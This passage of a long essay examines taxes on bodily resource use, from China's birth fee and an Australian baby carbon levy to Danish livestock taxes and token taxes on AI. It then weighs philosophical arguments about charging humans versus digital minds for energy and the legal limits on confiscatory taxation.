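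Many parents resisted by not paying. Gao and Lu (2006), two family planning officials in the city of Dezhou, surveyed its 12 counties and districts for *德州市社会抚养费征收情况调查报告* and found widespread failure to collect the fee. Some families had no money, and others had it but refused to pay.

The legal scholar Chen Zheng (2014) argued in *社会抚养费制度与公民生育权的冲突及解决途径* that China's social maintenance fee restricted the right to have children more than the constitution allowed. Chen proposed replacing it with a "population adjustment tax" that everyone would pay at the same rate, regardless of income. Chen expected people to accept the tax more readily because taxes are a familiar part of daily life. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but it closely matches the third premise of the worry about footprint taxes, that a flat tax would meet less resistance than an open penalty for the same act.

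In 2021, China abolished the fee it charged parents who exceeded the birth quota. The legislature removed every penalty for excess births that August, although a three-child limit formally remained, according to NPC Observer's *Invalidating Compulsory Parentage Testing as a Tool to Enforce Birth Quotas* (2021). In September, the State Council announced the end of the rules for collecting the fee, citing changes in the country's population (*State Council abolishes administrative regulations*, 2021). In December, the Chongqing Finance Bureau's *关于清理社会抚养费有关政策的通知* (2021) gave local offices until the 25th to clear away the remaining policies on the fee.

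The first article of China's National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国人口与计划生育法* (2001), the family planning law as amended in 2021, still refers to resources and the environment, even though the fee has been repealed. The government repealed it after deciding that the country needed more children, and since 2025 it has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. That reason for repeal would offer little protection to humans in an economy that no longer needs them.

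### A carbon levy on babies

In *Personal carbon trading*, a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia*, the Australian obstetrician Barry Walters (2007) suggested that families with more than a set number of children, perhaps two, should pay for enough trees to absorb each additional child's emissions. An Australian emitted about 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a hectare of mature forest absorbed about 6. That implies just under 3 hectares per child, which Walters raised to 4 to allow for slow growth, fire and disease. The levy would be at least A$5,000 at birth, to buy and plant the land, then A$400 to A$800 a year for the rest of the child's life. People who used contraceptives or had themselves sterilised would earn carbon credits.

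Over Walters's assumed lifespan of 80 years, the payments total A$37,000 to A$69,000 for about 1,360 tonnes of emissions, or A$27 to A$51 a tonne, which is an ordinary carbon price. Unlike a carbon tax, the levy would not depend on how much the child went on to emit. It would be the same for an adult who lived on solar power and never flew as for one who drove and flew often. If Australia had both, it would tax the same emissions twice.

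Smith (2008), in *Personal carbon trading*, objected that Walters wanted to judge people by their anticipated emissions, not their actual ones. Smith, a father of four, added that sick, old and disabled people often cause extra emissions, so the same logic could be used to punish them. He also asked what would happen to those who could not pay. In DNA's *‘Baby tax will save the planet’*, a spokeswoman for the Australian Family Association said that large families use fewer resources per head than other households. If she is right, the levy would have charged the households that use the least per head.

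The health promotion specialist Garry Egger, whose article Walters was answering, agreed that the debate about population needed reopening, but few others responded as favourably. New Matilda's *From Baby Bonus to Breathing Tax* (2007) describes reactions of indignation, scepticism and disbelief. Walters had written that babies were a source of emissions "not simply by breathing" but by consuming so much, yet headlines focused on the breathing. Australia never adopted the levy.

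### Taxing cows

Denmark plans to tax the greenhouse gases that livestock emit. No country taxes the gases that people give off, and human breath adds almost nothing to climate change. New Mobility News' *World's first* (2024) reports that the Danish tax will start in 2030 at 300 kroner (about €40) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and rise to 750 kroner in 2035. A 60% deduction lowers the effective rates to 120 and 300 kroner. The average Danish dairy cow emits 5.6 tonnes a year, according to Fortune (2024), so the annual tax per cow would be 672 kroner (about $96) at first and 1,680 kroner at the 2035 rate.

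The deduction seems to work like a free allowance. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* cites a report that the most climate-efficient farms could pay almost nothing, which would make sense if the state exempted 60% of a typical animal's emissions and charged the full rate on the rest. The average cow would then emit 3.36 untaxed tonnes and 2.24 taxed ones. The farmer's bill would still be 672 kroner, but cutting a tonne would save 300 kroner instead of 120. This would be a good way to tax a body, because it would leave most of the unavoidable emissions untaxed and charge the full rate on those the farmer can reduce.

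Farmers' representatives negotiated the tax with the government as part of a wider agreement. For at least the first two years, the revenue will go into a fund for the livestock industry's green transition. The state is also paying for new technology, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 10 billion kroner for biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil.

The tax has survived a change of government so far. The coalition agreement of June 2026 includes it, along with a ban on expanding pig farms, according to Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026). But on 26 November 2026 Denmark's independent climate council estimated that the wider agreement could fall 1.4 million tonnes short of its target of cutting at least 2.2 million tonnes in 2030. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports the council's view that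 technology in barns and manure stores can't close the gap. Livestock will emit about 6.0 million tonnes in 2030, 3.2 million of them from digestion, and farms can reduce digestive emissions only so far without keeping fewer cows. The council suggested keeping fewer animals, switching to other kinds, or changing how farms produce.

New Zealand gave up on a similar tax. In 2022, its government announced a levy on farm emissions and promised to spend the proceeds on research, technology and payments to farmers who cut their emissions. Farmers' protests and a change of government ended the plan, and in October 2025 ministers ruled out any tax on agricultural methane. Returning the money to the industry may have helped in Denmark, but it was not enough in New Zealand. In both countries, the resistance came from the animals' owners, who could vote and protest. Humans would have every reason to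 resist a tax on their own bodies just as hard, and they could do so through elections for as long as their votes counted.

### Charging people by weight

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Weigh More, Pay More* (2012) that airlines should charge heavier passengers more. An aircraft burns as much extra fuel to carry a kilogram of passenger as a kilogram of luggage, but airlines charge only for the luggage. Singer took his numbers from Tony Webber, a former chief economist of Qantas. If the standard weight were 75 kilograms, a 100-kilogram passenger would pay a $29 surcharge on a return trip from Sydney to London, and a 50-kilogram passenger would get a $29 discount.

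This has the same structure as a tax with an equal dividend, and the airline makes no money from the scheme if the standard is the average weight. Singer meant the surcharge to stop light passengers from paying for heavy ones, not to punish anyone, and noted that flying, unlike health care, is not a human right. The argument does not extend very easily to a tax on subsistence use, because people can avoid the surcharge by staying at home but cannot decline to eat or keep warm.

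In the same year, Liao, Sandberg and Roache's paper *Human Engineering and Climate Change* discussed altering people so that they do less harm to the climate. One idea was to use drugs that make meat unpleasant to eat, and another was to make future people smaller. They estimated that if Americans were 15 centimetres shorter on average, they would weigh between a fifth and a quarter less and their bodies would use 15 to 18% less energy. Parents could achieve this by selecting embryos, or doctors could give children hormones that end growth early.

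For a body that runs on 100 watts, that saves 15 to 18 watts, less than 1% of the average person's 2,500 watts of primary energy use. Under a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a shorter person would save about $7 a year. The effect on land would be larger. If farmland use fell in proportion to the energy in people's food, each person would need about 0.5 hectares instead of 0.6. Liao and colleagues also expected smaller people to use less fuel in cars and wear out fewer clothes. But the direct energy saving is so small that an energy tax would give people almost no reason to shrink.

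Liao and colleagues insisted that any such change must be voluntary, though they allowed for encouragement through tax breaks or subsidised health care. They argued only that the idea deserved consideration alongside more familiar proposals, not that anyone should adopt it. In most cases, the parents would choose and the child would live with the result. A tax break also has to be funded, and a generous one for small bodies would be hard to distinguish from a surcharge on everyone else.

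### Computers become the target

Governments have sometimes taxed energy used in homes more heavily than energy used by computers. In 2017, Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres by 97% to attract them, while households still paid the full rate. The discount lasted until July 2023, so the legislature favoured servers over human bodies for six years even though it had no digital voters.

Pressure to tax resource use now falls mostly on data centres rather than people. In June 2025, Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for the electricity of large data centres and added a yearly fee of $2 million to $5 million, depending on peak demand. Part of the purpose was to help poorer households save energy. But the law also extended the exemption for servers and software to 35 years. For water, the legislature relied on permits. Developers of the data centres that use the most water must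 have the state review their plans before they apply.

Other American charges aim to stop households from paying for power lines and plants built for AI. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator approved a similar rule that November, to start in 2027. In January 2026, the White House and several governors urged PJM, the largest American grid operator, to hold an auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants.

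None of these charges could fall on a human body by accident. A threshold of 25 megawatts equals the average energy use of 10,000 people, far more than any home uses. The Ohio rule is also useful because it charges for reserved electricity, so a company can't immediately shrink its bill by installing more efficient chips. But a threshold per site could fail to cover digital minds if they became efficient enough to run in small buildings.

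### Taxing tokens

A token tax would charge for tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI processes, instead of the energy it uses. AI companies already bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without large AI companies would get revenue too.

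Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other things, and AI companies with revenue below a threshold. They also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits become very large. They aim to protect public revenue while people are still the main consumers, and leave aside the later stage, when AI itself consumes resources and Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI capital would apply.

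Collecting the tax would be difficult. Only the AI company knows exactly how many tokens its model used, including those spent on reasoning the customer never sees, and the same sentence takes a different number of tokens in different languages and models. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which rent out the computers, to check the reported numbers. If that failed, the state would charge a standard amount based on typical use, and demand access to the inside of the model only as a last resort. A firm that ran its own model on its own chips could avoid all of these measures. Irwin and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and suggest registering or monitoring advanced chips. A digital mind that owned its hardware would be even harder to tax this way, since nobody would be selling it tokens, and an emulation might not produce tokens at all.

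They also expect resistance from powerful governments, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. They therefore propose that several countries adopt the token tax together.

### How an energy tax could change its target

An alternative to taxing tokens is to tax each computing operation, but Irwin and colleagues argue that this would be unstable. If better software produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations would raise half as much, while a token tax would raise the same amount. This holds for a fixed charge per token, but they define their tax as a percentage of the price, so it would also raise less if competition led sellers to pass the saving on as lower prices.

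The difference matters more for an energy tax, because both better chips and better software reduce its revenue. No government has adopted a general energy tax to restrain AI, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a country taxes energy at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and its people use 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year while its AI systems use 900 billion. The tax raises $10 billion a year, 90% of it from AI use. Then chips become 100 times more efficient, and later better software halves the number of operations needed, while the AI systems keep doing the same amount of work.

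| Tax and payer | At first | After better chips | After better software too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy tax, paid by AI | $9 billion | $90 million | $45 million |
| Energy tax, paid by people | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Computation tax, paid by AI | $9 billion | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Fixed charge per token, paid by AI | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

The better chips raise the human share of the energy tax from 10% to 92%, although the law hasn't changed and no person pays more. But if the state wanted to collect $10 billion again, it would have to raise the rate to about 9.2 cents, and a person with average use would owe about $2,000 a year instead of $219. Lawmakers could present the increase as restoring a tax on AI to its original yield. The Chinese fee suggests a motive. Local governments came to depend on its revenue, which gave them a reason to keep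 collecting it whether or not it still served its purpose.

The shift may not happen, because AI systems might do 100 times as much work on the better chips. They would then use as much energy as before and still pay 90% of the tax. Irwin and colleagues discuss this effect, known as Jevons' paradox after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. But if the extra work came from 100 times as many digital minds, each would pay a hundredth as much, and an equal dividend would still move money from people to them.

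A computation tax could not become a tax on human bodies in this way. People would pay some of it through the price of AI services, but they don't need computer chips to digest food or keep warm. As software improved, the revenue would shrink and the state would have to raise the rate, but the tax would still apply only to machines and their customers. The risk to human bodies would come later, if the government gave up on raising enough money from computers and decided to tax something that people could not stop using.

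## Is it fair to charge beings for needs they did not choose?

Nobody chooses to need food, warmth or farmland, so a tax on them charges people for something they cannot help. But digital minds did not choose to need electricity either, and they cannot run on a kilowatt-hour that has already been used to heat a house.

### The energy-budget argument

Shulman and Bostrom conjecture that the energy one person uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, they think, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds, because the same energy would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

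The argument assumes that digital minds matter morally and that a month of digital life is worth about as much as a month of human life. It also depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom offer hardly any evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. At the central estimate for current hardware, a digital mind needs about 700 watts of fuel, so the average person's 2,500 watts would run 3.6 of them. But a digital mind uses more energy than a person gets from food.

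Even a ratio of 120 would justify rationing better than it would justify a tax. A tax leaves the energy to whoever can pay the most, who may not be the one who benefits most from it. For example, a company running a million advertising bots could outbid a village that needs heat.

Digital minds might not welcome the argument either, since it would favour switching off an old model if a new one ran on half the energy. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will often lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds anyway, to make room for more productive ones. They add that a mind that dies young but could have lived much longer may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend its life.

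### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans who were no longer useful should hand over everything they have and die out, but they themselves prefer a compromise.

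A super-beneficiary gets more well-being from each kilowatt-hour, but its well-being counts the same as anyone else's. What Shulman and Bostrom call a "super-patient" has a higher moral status than humans, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human ones. The idea of super-patients is more controversial, and the case for charging humans does not depend on it.

Whether digital minds could be super-beneficiaries depends partly on what well-being is.

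| What makes a life go well | How a digital mind could get more of it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More years of good life | Low running costs, or faster thought | Nobody knows the running costs |
| Pleasure | Pleasures that are more frequent or more intense | Peak pleasure may be the same in every mind |
| Satisfied preferences | Preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist | Some philosophers ignore unreasonable preferences |
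| A list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement | More of each good than any human could manage | Too much of one good may crowd out the others |
| Flourishing as the kind of being one is | Fuller use of its characteristic abilities | It is unclear what superhuman flourishing would be |

The energy-budget argument relies mostly on the first row. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a low cost of living matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and takes costs into account.

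Their case for stronger pleasures draws on evolution. An animal can lose every chance of reproducing within moments in a fire, whereas no single meal affects its chances nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. The Arb Research post expresses doubt that peak pleasure can differ between minds, because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. A reader replied that if one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, and another's is 40 times, the two people cannot have both equally intense worst pains and equally intense best pleasures. The post's author accepted that this was a problem.

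Unusually strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Economists describe a being's preferences with a utility function *u*, but *au* + *b* describes the same choices for any positive *a*. Comparing two minds' utility numbers therefore cannot establish that one wants something more than the other does.

The size of a mind may matter too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mind using energy *E* has well-being *E*^*k*. Splitting that energy equally among *n* smaller minds multiplies total well-being by

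*n*^(1 − *k*)

A hundred small minds have ten times the well-being of one large mind if *k* is 0.5, but only a hundredth of it if *k* is 2. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of about human size were the most efficient. The energy might be better used to run billions of insect-like minds or a few giant ones, in which case both people and the digital minds that resembled them would lose out.

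### One large claim against many small ones

Shulman and Bostrom list fast copying among the ways to create super-beneficiaries. The Arb Research post objects that this confuses a group's total well-being with the efficiency of each member. A thousand digital minds may together have more well-being than one person, but their number does not make any one of them more efficient.

Whether we add up gains or compare individuals matters a great deal for a tax. In the example of a 5-cent energy tax with 8 trillion digital minds, an equal dividend leaves each human about $1,083 a year worse off and each digital mind $1.08 better off. A person at the World Bank's line for extreme poverty lives on about $1,095 a year. If a digital mind costs $33 a year to run, $1.08 keeps it running for 12 days. When we add up the gains, the loss to one human, roughly a year of a poor person's subsistence, pays for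 33 years of digital life. When we compare the person with each digital mind in turn, the person always loses more than the digital mind gains.

Philosophers disagree about when it is right to add up different individuals' claims. Most people would save a hundred strangers rather than one, but many would not let one person die to spare a million others a headache. In Shulman and Bostrom's shortage, each of the ten digital minds stands to lose a year of life, so even someone who refuses to add up headaches might favour them. Under the tax, each digital mind has less at stake, as in the headache case, at least while it can afford to keep running without the dividend.

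### Subsistence and luxury

The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, which people need in order to live, from luxury emissions, which they could do without. Shue's article *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* traces the distinction to 1992, when Shue feared that proposed carbon markets would price people out of energy if they could afford only fossil fuels. *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, published the following year, treated the fair allocation of emissions as a separate question from who should pay to prevent global warming. In a later talk, summarised by the University of Edinburgh (2017), Shue argued that poor people should not have to give up emissions they need to live so that rich people can keep their luxuries.

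The food that a body burns, at a rate of 100 watts, is clearly subsistence. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax on the energy in that food would be about $44 a year, a small part of the average person's $1,095 bill. The additional energy used to grow and cook the food, and to heat a home, would also count as subsistence, but the energy used for a long-haul holiday would not. The average person uses 0.6 hectares of farmland, and the 0.2 hectares of cropland are easier to justify as subsistence than the pasture, at least for people who can eat well without meat.

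Digital minds have subsistence needs too. One that stops without electricity needs its first few hundred watts, while running at a thousand times human speed might be a luxury. If there is enough energy for everyone's basic needs, a state can tax human holidays and digital speed without taxing those needs. If there isn't enough, Shue's distinction doesn't settle who should go without, and the energy-budget argument applies again. One good reply for humans would be that an operator can save a digital mind and restart it when power is cheaper, but nobody can restart a person who has starved.

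People can have a right to use something and still owe payment for it. Burkett (2026), in *On Cruise Ships and Vital Needs*, restates the common view that people have no duty to reduce their subsistence emissions. Even if that is true, they may still owe something for those emissions. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's locked cabin to survive a blizzard, eats the food and burns the furniture. Feinberg thought the hiker acts rightly but should compensate the owner afterwards. By the same reasoning, people who can afford to pay for the energy their bodies need may owe something to whoever goes without it.

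This reasoning protects people from starving, but it would let a state tax away nearly all of the retired person's $400,000. It also assumes that the resources belong to someone else, as the furniture the hiker burned did. A farmer who eats what grows on their own land has taken nothing from anyone, unless digital minds already have a claim to the land.

Some philosophers defend subsistence emissions as a kind of self-defence. Vance (2021), in *Justifying Subsistence Emissions*, objects that self-defence permits harming someone who poses a threat, and the victims of climate change threaten nobody. Vance compares emitters to a dying person who can survive only by making a medicine whose fumes will kill an innocent roommate. Making the medicine would be wrong, and Vance concludes that eating and keeping warm would be wrong too if one person's emissions harmed others. Vance avoids this result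 by arguing that they don't. The comparison works badly for clean energy, because someone who uses the output of a solar panel denies it to others but does not poison them.

### Expensive tastes and cold bodies

If everyone should have an equal share, it matters a great deal whether that means equal resources or an equal chance of a good life, because beings with bodies need more resources than digital minds to get as much out of life. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 for equal resources. Under his theory, the state should compensate people for weak physical or mental powers but not for expensive tastes. Dworkin's character Louis, who needs plovers' eggs and ancient claret to be as content as other people, would therefore get no extra money.

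Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed about Louis, but because Louis had deliberately cultivated the taste. Cohen judged disadvantages by whether people could have avoided them or could get rid of them now. Philosophers call such views luck egalitarianism. Their central claim, according to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2024), is that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own.

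One of Cohen's examples is very similar to the case of an energy tax. Some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as everyone else. Cohen argues that Dworkin's theory treats this need as an expensive taste and leaves them to pay for it, although they cannot help it. Cohen would help them, and would also help poor people in Britain with their winter electricity bills, both because being cold stops people from doing things and because it is unpleasant in itself.

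Cohen's view applies easily to all bodies, because nobody chose to need 100 watts of food and the cropland to grow it. Dworkin's theory could reach a similar result if the body's needs count as a physical limitation. Dworkin decides how much help people with such limitations should get by imagining an insurance market. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2017* (2017) explains that the test is how much insurance the average person would have bought if nobody knew who had the handicap. The state then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits.

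Dworkin's insurance calculation is easy to extend to digital minds. A mind that did not know whether it would be one of 8 billion humans or one of 8 trillion digital minds would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human and owing an extra $1,084 a year in energy tax. Full insurance against this tax would cost about $1.08 a year, or roughly 3% of what a digital mind costs to run, and any cautious mind would buy it. But the premium rises with the share of minds that are human. With only one digital mind per human, it would be $542, which a mind living on $33 a year could not pay.

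Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2023* (2023) raises two objections to Dworkin's hypothetical insurance. Nobody actually chose to buy it, and the average policy might pay too little to cover a disabled person's needs. Inadequate payouts would be a real danger if digital minds set the amount of cover, because they might badly underestimate what a body needs.

Relational egalitarians, another group of philosophers, see justice as a matter of equal social relations and think luck is the wrong focus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*. They could object to a tax that left humans dependent on the goodwill of digital minds, even if every human got the money back.

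Whether a need was expensive when it arose can also matter. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, gives the example of Steve, who cultivates a taste for steak when a steak costs £2, the same as a hamburger. Steak then rises to £10 while hamburgers stay at £2. Cohen's later work supports helping Steve, because he could not have foreseen the rise. People born before digital minds exist are in a similar position, because their needs were ordinary until minds that cost less to sustain appeared.

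### Would staying biological be a choice?

Unlike Steve, humans might one day be able to escape their bodily needs. If people could become emulations, a state could offer to upload everyone for free and treat the footprint of anyone who refused as an expensive taste. Cohen's theory seems to support this. Cohen thinks someone who can now overcome a disadvantage may ask others to pay for overcoming it, but may not ask for compensation instead unless overcoming it would cost more.

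The argument also requires people to survive becoming emulations of their brains. Bostrom and Shulman hold that such an emulation can be conscious, and that becoming one can count as survival, much as waking from a coma does.

The offer would make no sense on current hardware, because even the simplest brain emulation would owe about $123,000 a year at the 5-cent rate, over a hundred times the average person's bill. But suppose emulations have become efficient enough to run on 25 watts.

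People who refused could still say that uploading might kill them. According to the Arb Research post, some philosophers defend theories that seem to imply that nothing without biological neurons is conscious. If they are right, the emulation would act like the person without experiencing anything. Others could accept that the emulation was conscious but deny that it was the same person. If the scan left the body unharmed, there would be both an emulation and a person who still needed food, and the state would save energy only if that person died. The emulation's report that it had survived would not settle the dispute, because an exact copy of the person's memories would lead it to report this whether or not it was true.

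Even a small doubt about surviving an upload could make it reasonable to refuse. Uploading would save a person about $1,084 a year in tax, worth about $27,000 as a lump sum at 4% interest. Rennert and colleagues value an American life at $10 million, so a 0.3% risk of death would be equivalent to losing $30,000. Someone who cared only about the tax would therefore need to be about 99.7% sure of surviving. A tax ten times as high would reduce the required certainty to about 97%, and other benefits, such as a longer life, could reduce it further.

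Uploading is not a fair alternative for a person who reasonably regards it as death. Vance makes a similar point about emissions, arguing that people cannot consent to something merely by doing it if their only other option is to die. A person who refused to upload and kept eating would not, by doing so, have agreed to pay whatever the state charged for food.

Cohen's theory is also more favorable to refusers than it first seems. He imagines someone with an expensive taste in music who turns down free therapy to change it, and thinks the state might still owe that person something. The music lover values the music and would be glad if it cost less. By contrast, people whose religion required a monument *because* it was expensive could not complain about the expense. Those who want to stay biological are like the music lover, since they value their bodies, not the energy and land their bodies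 use.

Cohen later went further and argued, in a passage Knight quotes, that we cannot reasonably expect people to give up tastes they identify with, because this would alienate them from "what is deep in them". This argument would protect nearly everyone who wanted to keep a human body. Knight objects that almost any taste people choose to develop reflects some judgement about what is worth doing, so Cohen's view comes close to compensating everyone for everything.

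The case for compensation is weakest for someone who is certain that uploading is safe and stays biological only because they like real steak. They are in much the same position as Louis. But to identify such people, the tax office would have to investigate their beliefs about personal identity, and everyone would have a reason to claim to have doubts. Cohen mocks a similar intrusion by imagining an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today.

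Children would need separate treatment. A child born after uploading became safe would not have chosen a body, but the parents would have chosen to have a biological child. Charging the child would punish them for their parents' decision, while charging the parents would resemble China's former fee for extra births.

### Substrate non-discrimination in both directions

Shulman and Bostrom's principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two minds that work in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A state that accepted this could not give a person's hunger less weight because it occurred in a biological brain. An open surcharge on biological minds would be very hard to defend. But a flat energy tax applies regardless of what anyone is made of, so lawmakers could claim to respect the principle even though people with bodies paid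 more per head.

The principle also makes it harder to defend a humans-only allowance. An emulation that thinks and feels exactly as its human neighbour does has the same moral status, and lawmakers would have to explain why only the neighbour got free energy. Shulman and Bostrom consider the reply that a community may favour its own members, as states favour their citizens. They warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans, and note that we may have closer social ties to a digital assistant than to a stranger abroad. Another reply is that humans deserve a larger share while they hold more power than digital minds. Humans would be unwise to rely on this argument, since it would count against them once digital minds held more power.

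A better defence of the allowance is that equal status does not require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman make this point with the example of offering a life-saving treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit more from it, over an older one. That example could favour digital minds, but the Arb Research post has one that favours humans. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If humans need more energy than digital minds to live, a state can give them more under a law that refers to need without mentioning biology.

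Humans might not always like the results of such a law. If the needs of an inefficient emulation counted equally, exempting its 280 kilowatts would cost the state as much as exempting 110 people. The state could instead make the emulation's creator pay for its upkeep. Bostrom and Shulman think that creators have a duty to consider the welfare of the AI systems they create.

The Arb Research post adds that the principle's name is misleading. It covers only beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks that only neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still give digital minds nothing. On that view, digital minds would have no lives to lose, so the energy-budget argument fails.

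### Minorities whose support is costly

Shulman and Bostrom defend some privileges for humans as a practical compromise, even if fundamental moral theory does not require them. They point to the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Most people expect to grow old, and anyone can become disabled, so taxpayers who support old and disabled people are partly insuring themselves. Digital minds that had never been human would have no such reason to support humans. Humans might instead resemble white rhinos, which survive because people value having them around, or the British royal family, which keeps its income for as long as Parliament agrees to pay it. In that case, humans would depend on the majority's continuing affection.

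Humans would have a stronger claim if digital minds owed them something. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that well-behaved early AI systems may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring to others. The same reasoning could apply to the people whose writing and work made digital minds possible. Their grandchildren would have a weaker claim on this basis, though they would need just as much food.

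## Could an environmental or efficiency purpose make expropriation look legitimate?

Humans who depended on a digital majority's affection might hope that courts would protect their property if that affection ended. A footprint tax would make that protection less reliable, because its supporters could justify it with reasons that judges and voters already accept, such as preventing pollution or putting scarce energy to better use.

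A measure can be lawful without being accepted or justified. Britain's Community Charge, a flat local tax on nearly every adult, was lawful when it took effect in England in 1990, but protesters rioted, millions of people did not pay, and the government replaced it in 1993. A majority might also accept a tax that ruins a minority, and judges might uphold it, even though no one has a good reason for it. Court rulings can establish what is lawful, and experiments can measure what people accept, but neither can establish whether a tax is justified.

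### A nature reserve and a petrol additive

In 1978, Costa Rica expropriated 15,800 hectares of coast and forest at Santa Elena to protect sea turtle nesting beaches and enlarge a national park that was too small for stable populations of pumas and jaguars. The owner, a mostly American-owned company, had bought the land in 1970 for about $395,000 and planned to build a resort. The company accepted the expropriation but wanted $6.4 million, while Costa Rica offered $1.9 million. They argued for 17 years, and Costa Rica agreed to arbitration only after the United States held up a $175 million development loan.

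The case went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body that handles foreign investors' claims against states. In *Compañía del Desarrollo de Santa Elena, S.A. v. Republic of Costa Rica* (2000), the arbitrators held that an environmental purpose can make a taking legitimate but does not reduce what the state owes the owner. They did not analyse the evidence that Costa Rica had an international duty to preserve the site, because it could not change the amount owed. They valued the land at $4.15 million as of 1978 and awarded $16 million, including interest. Critics objected that the tribunal had ignored the growing international effort to protect the environment.

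The company had kept possession of the land throughout. The arbitrators decided that Costa Rica had taken it anyway, because after the decree nobody could develop it or sell it for much. They added that a state can take property "gradually and by small steps", even if it presents none of those steps as a taking.

The arbitrators valued the land as of the day of the decree, because that was when the taking happened. A valuation as of 2000 would have had to allow for Costa Rica's environmental policy, which by then very probably ruled out a resort. The valuation date would also matter a great deal for a land tax. A plot that earns €10,000 a year in rent is worth €250,000 to a buyer who wants a 4% return. A permanent tax of 99% of the rent leaves the owner €100 a year and cuts the price to €2,500. If a state imposed the tax before buying the land, it could pay the full market price, which would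 be a hundredth of the land's earlier value.

A second case went much better for the government. Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. In 1999, California decided to ban MTBE after a university study of its risks. Methanex claimed the ban was a sham to help producers of ethanol, a rival additive, and pointed out that a large ethanol producer had donated to the governor's campaigns.

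Rowley, Veeder and Reisman's *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005) rejected this. The arbitrators could check the order of events (a law, a scientific study, a public hearing, then the governor's order), and it did not fit a plot. They stated a general rule that a regulation is not expropriation if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and follows due process, unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. They also found that they had no jurisdiction over the claim, so they did not need the rule to decide the case. Even so, Mann, in *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States*, took it to mean that such regulations will almost never count as expropriation. Mann had led an environmental think tank's brief, which the arbitrators relied on, and so was not a neutral reader.

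The two rulings are compatible, because Costa Rica openly took the land and California took nothing for itself. A good purpose doesn't excuse a state from paying for property it has taken, but it can help persuade a tribunal that the state was only regulating and owes nothing. A government that wants property without paying for it therefore has a reason to regulate or tax the owners instead of seizing it.

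### When does a tax become a taking?

Every tax takes money without compensation, so that alone cannot make a tax unlawful. In 2012, an ICSID tribunal considered when a tax does become unlawful, in a case that the American oil company Burlington brought against Ecuador. When oil prices soared, Ecuador had taxed the extra revenue, first at 50% and then at 99%. In November 2007, a barrel from one of Burlington's fields sold for $83.20. The state took $51.83 (62%) and the company kept $31.37.

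The tribunal started from customary international law, under which taxes may not discriminate or confiscate. A tax confiscates if it is so high that owners have to abandon their property or sell it at a distress price. The arbitrators looked mainly at whether the investment as a whole could still earn a commercial return, and treated the government's intentions as secondary. Burlington's profits had fallen a great deal, but its fields still brought in more cash than they cost to run. Two of the three arbitrators concluded that even the 99% tax was not expropriation. According to IISD's *Burlington v. Ecuador*, a separate tribunal reached the same conclusion in a case brought by Burlington's partner, Perenco.

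Ecuador also ignored Burlington's requests to adjust the company's share of the oil to make up for tax changes, as their contracts required. The tribunal held that this was a breach of contract but not an expropriation, because the company could still make money. If a state broke a promise of tax-free energy, humans who had relied on it could similarly have a strong claim for breach of that promise but a weak claim for expropriation.

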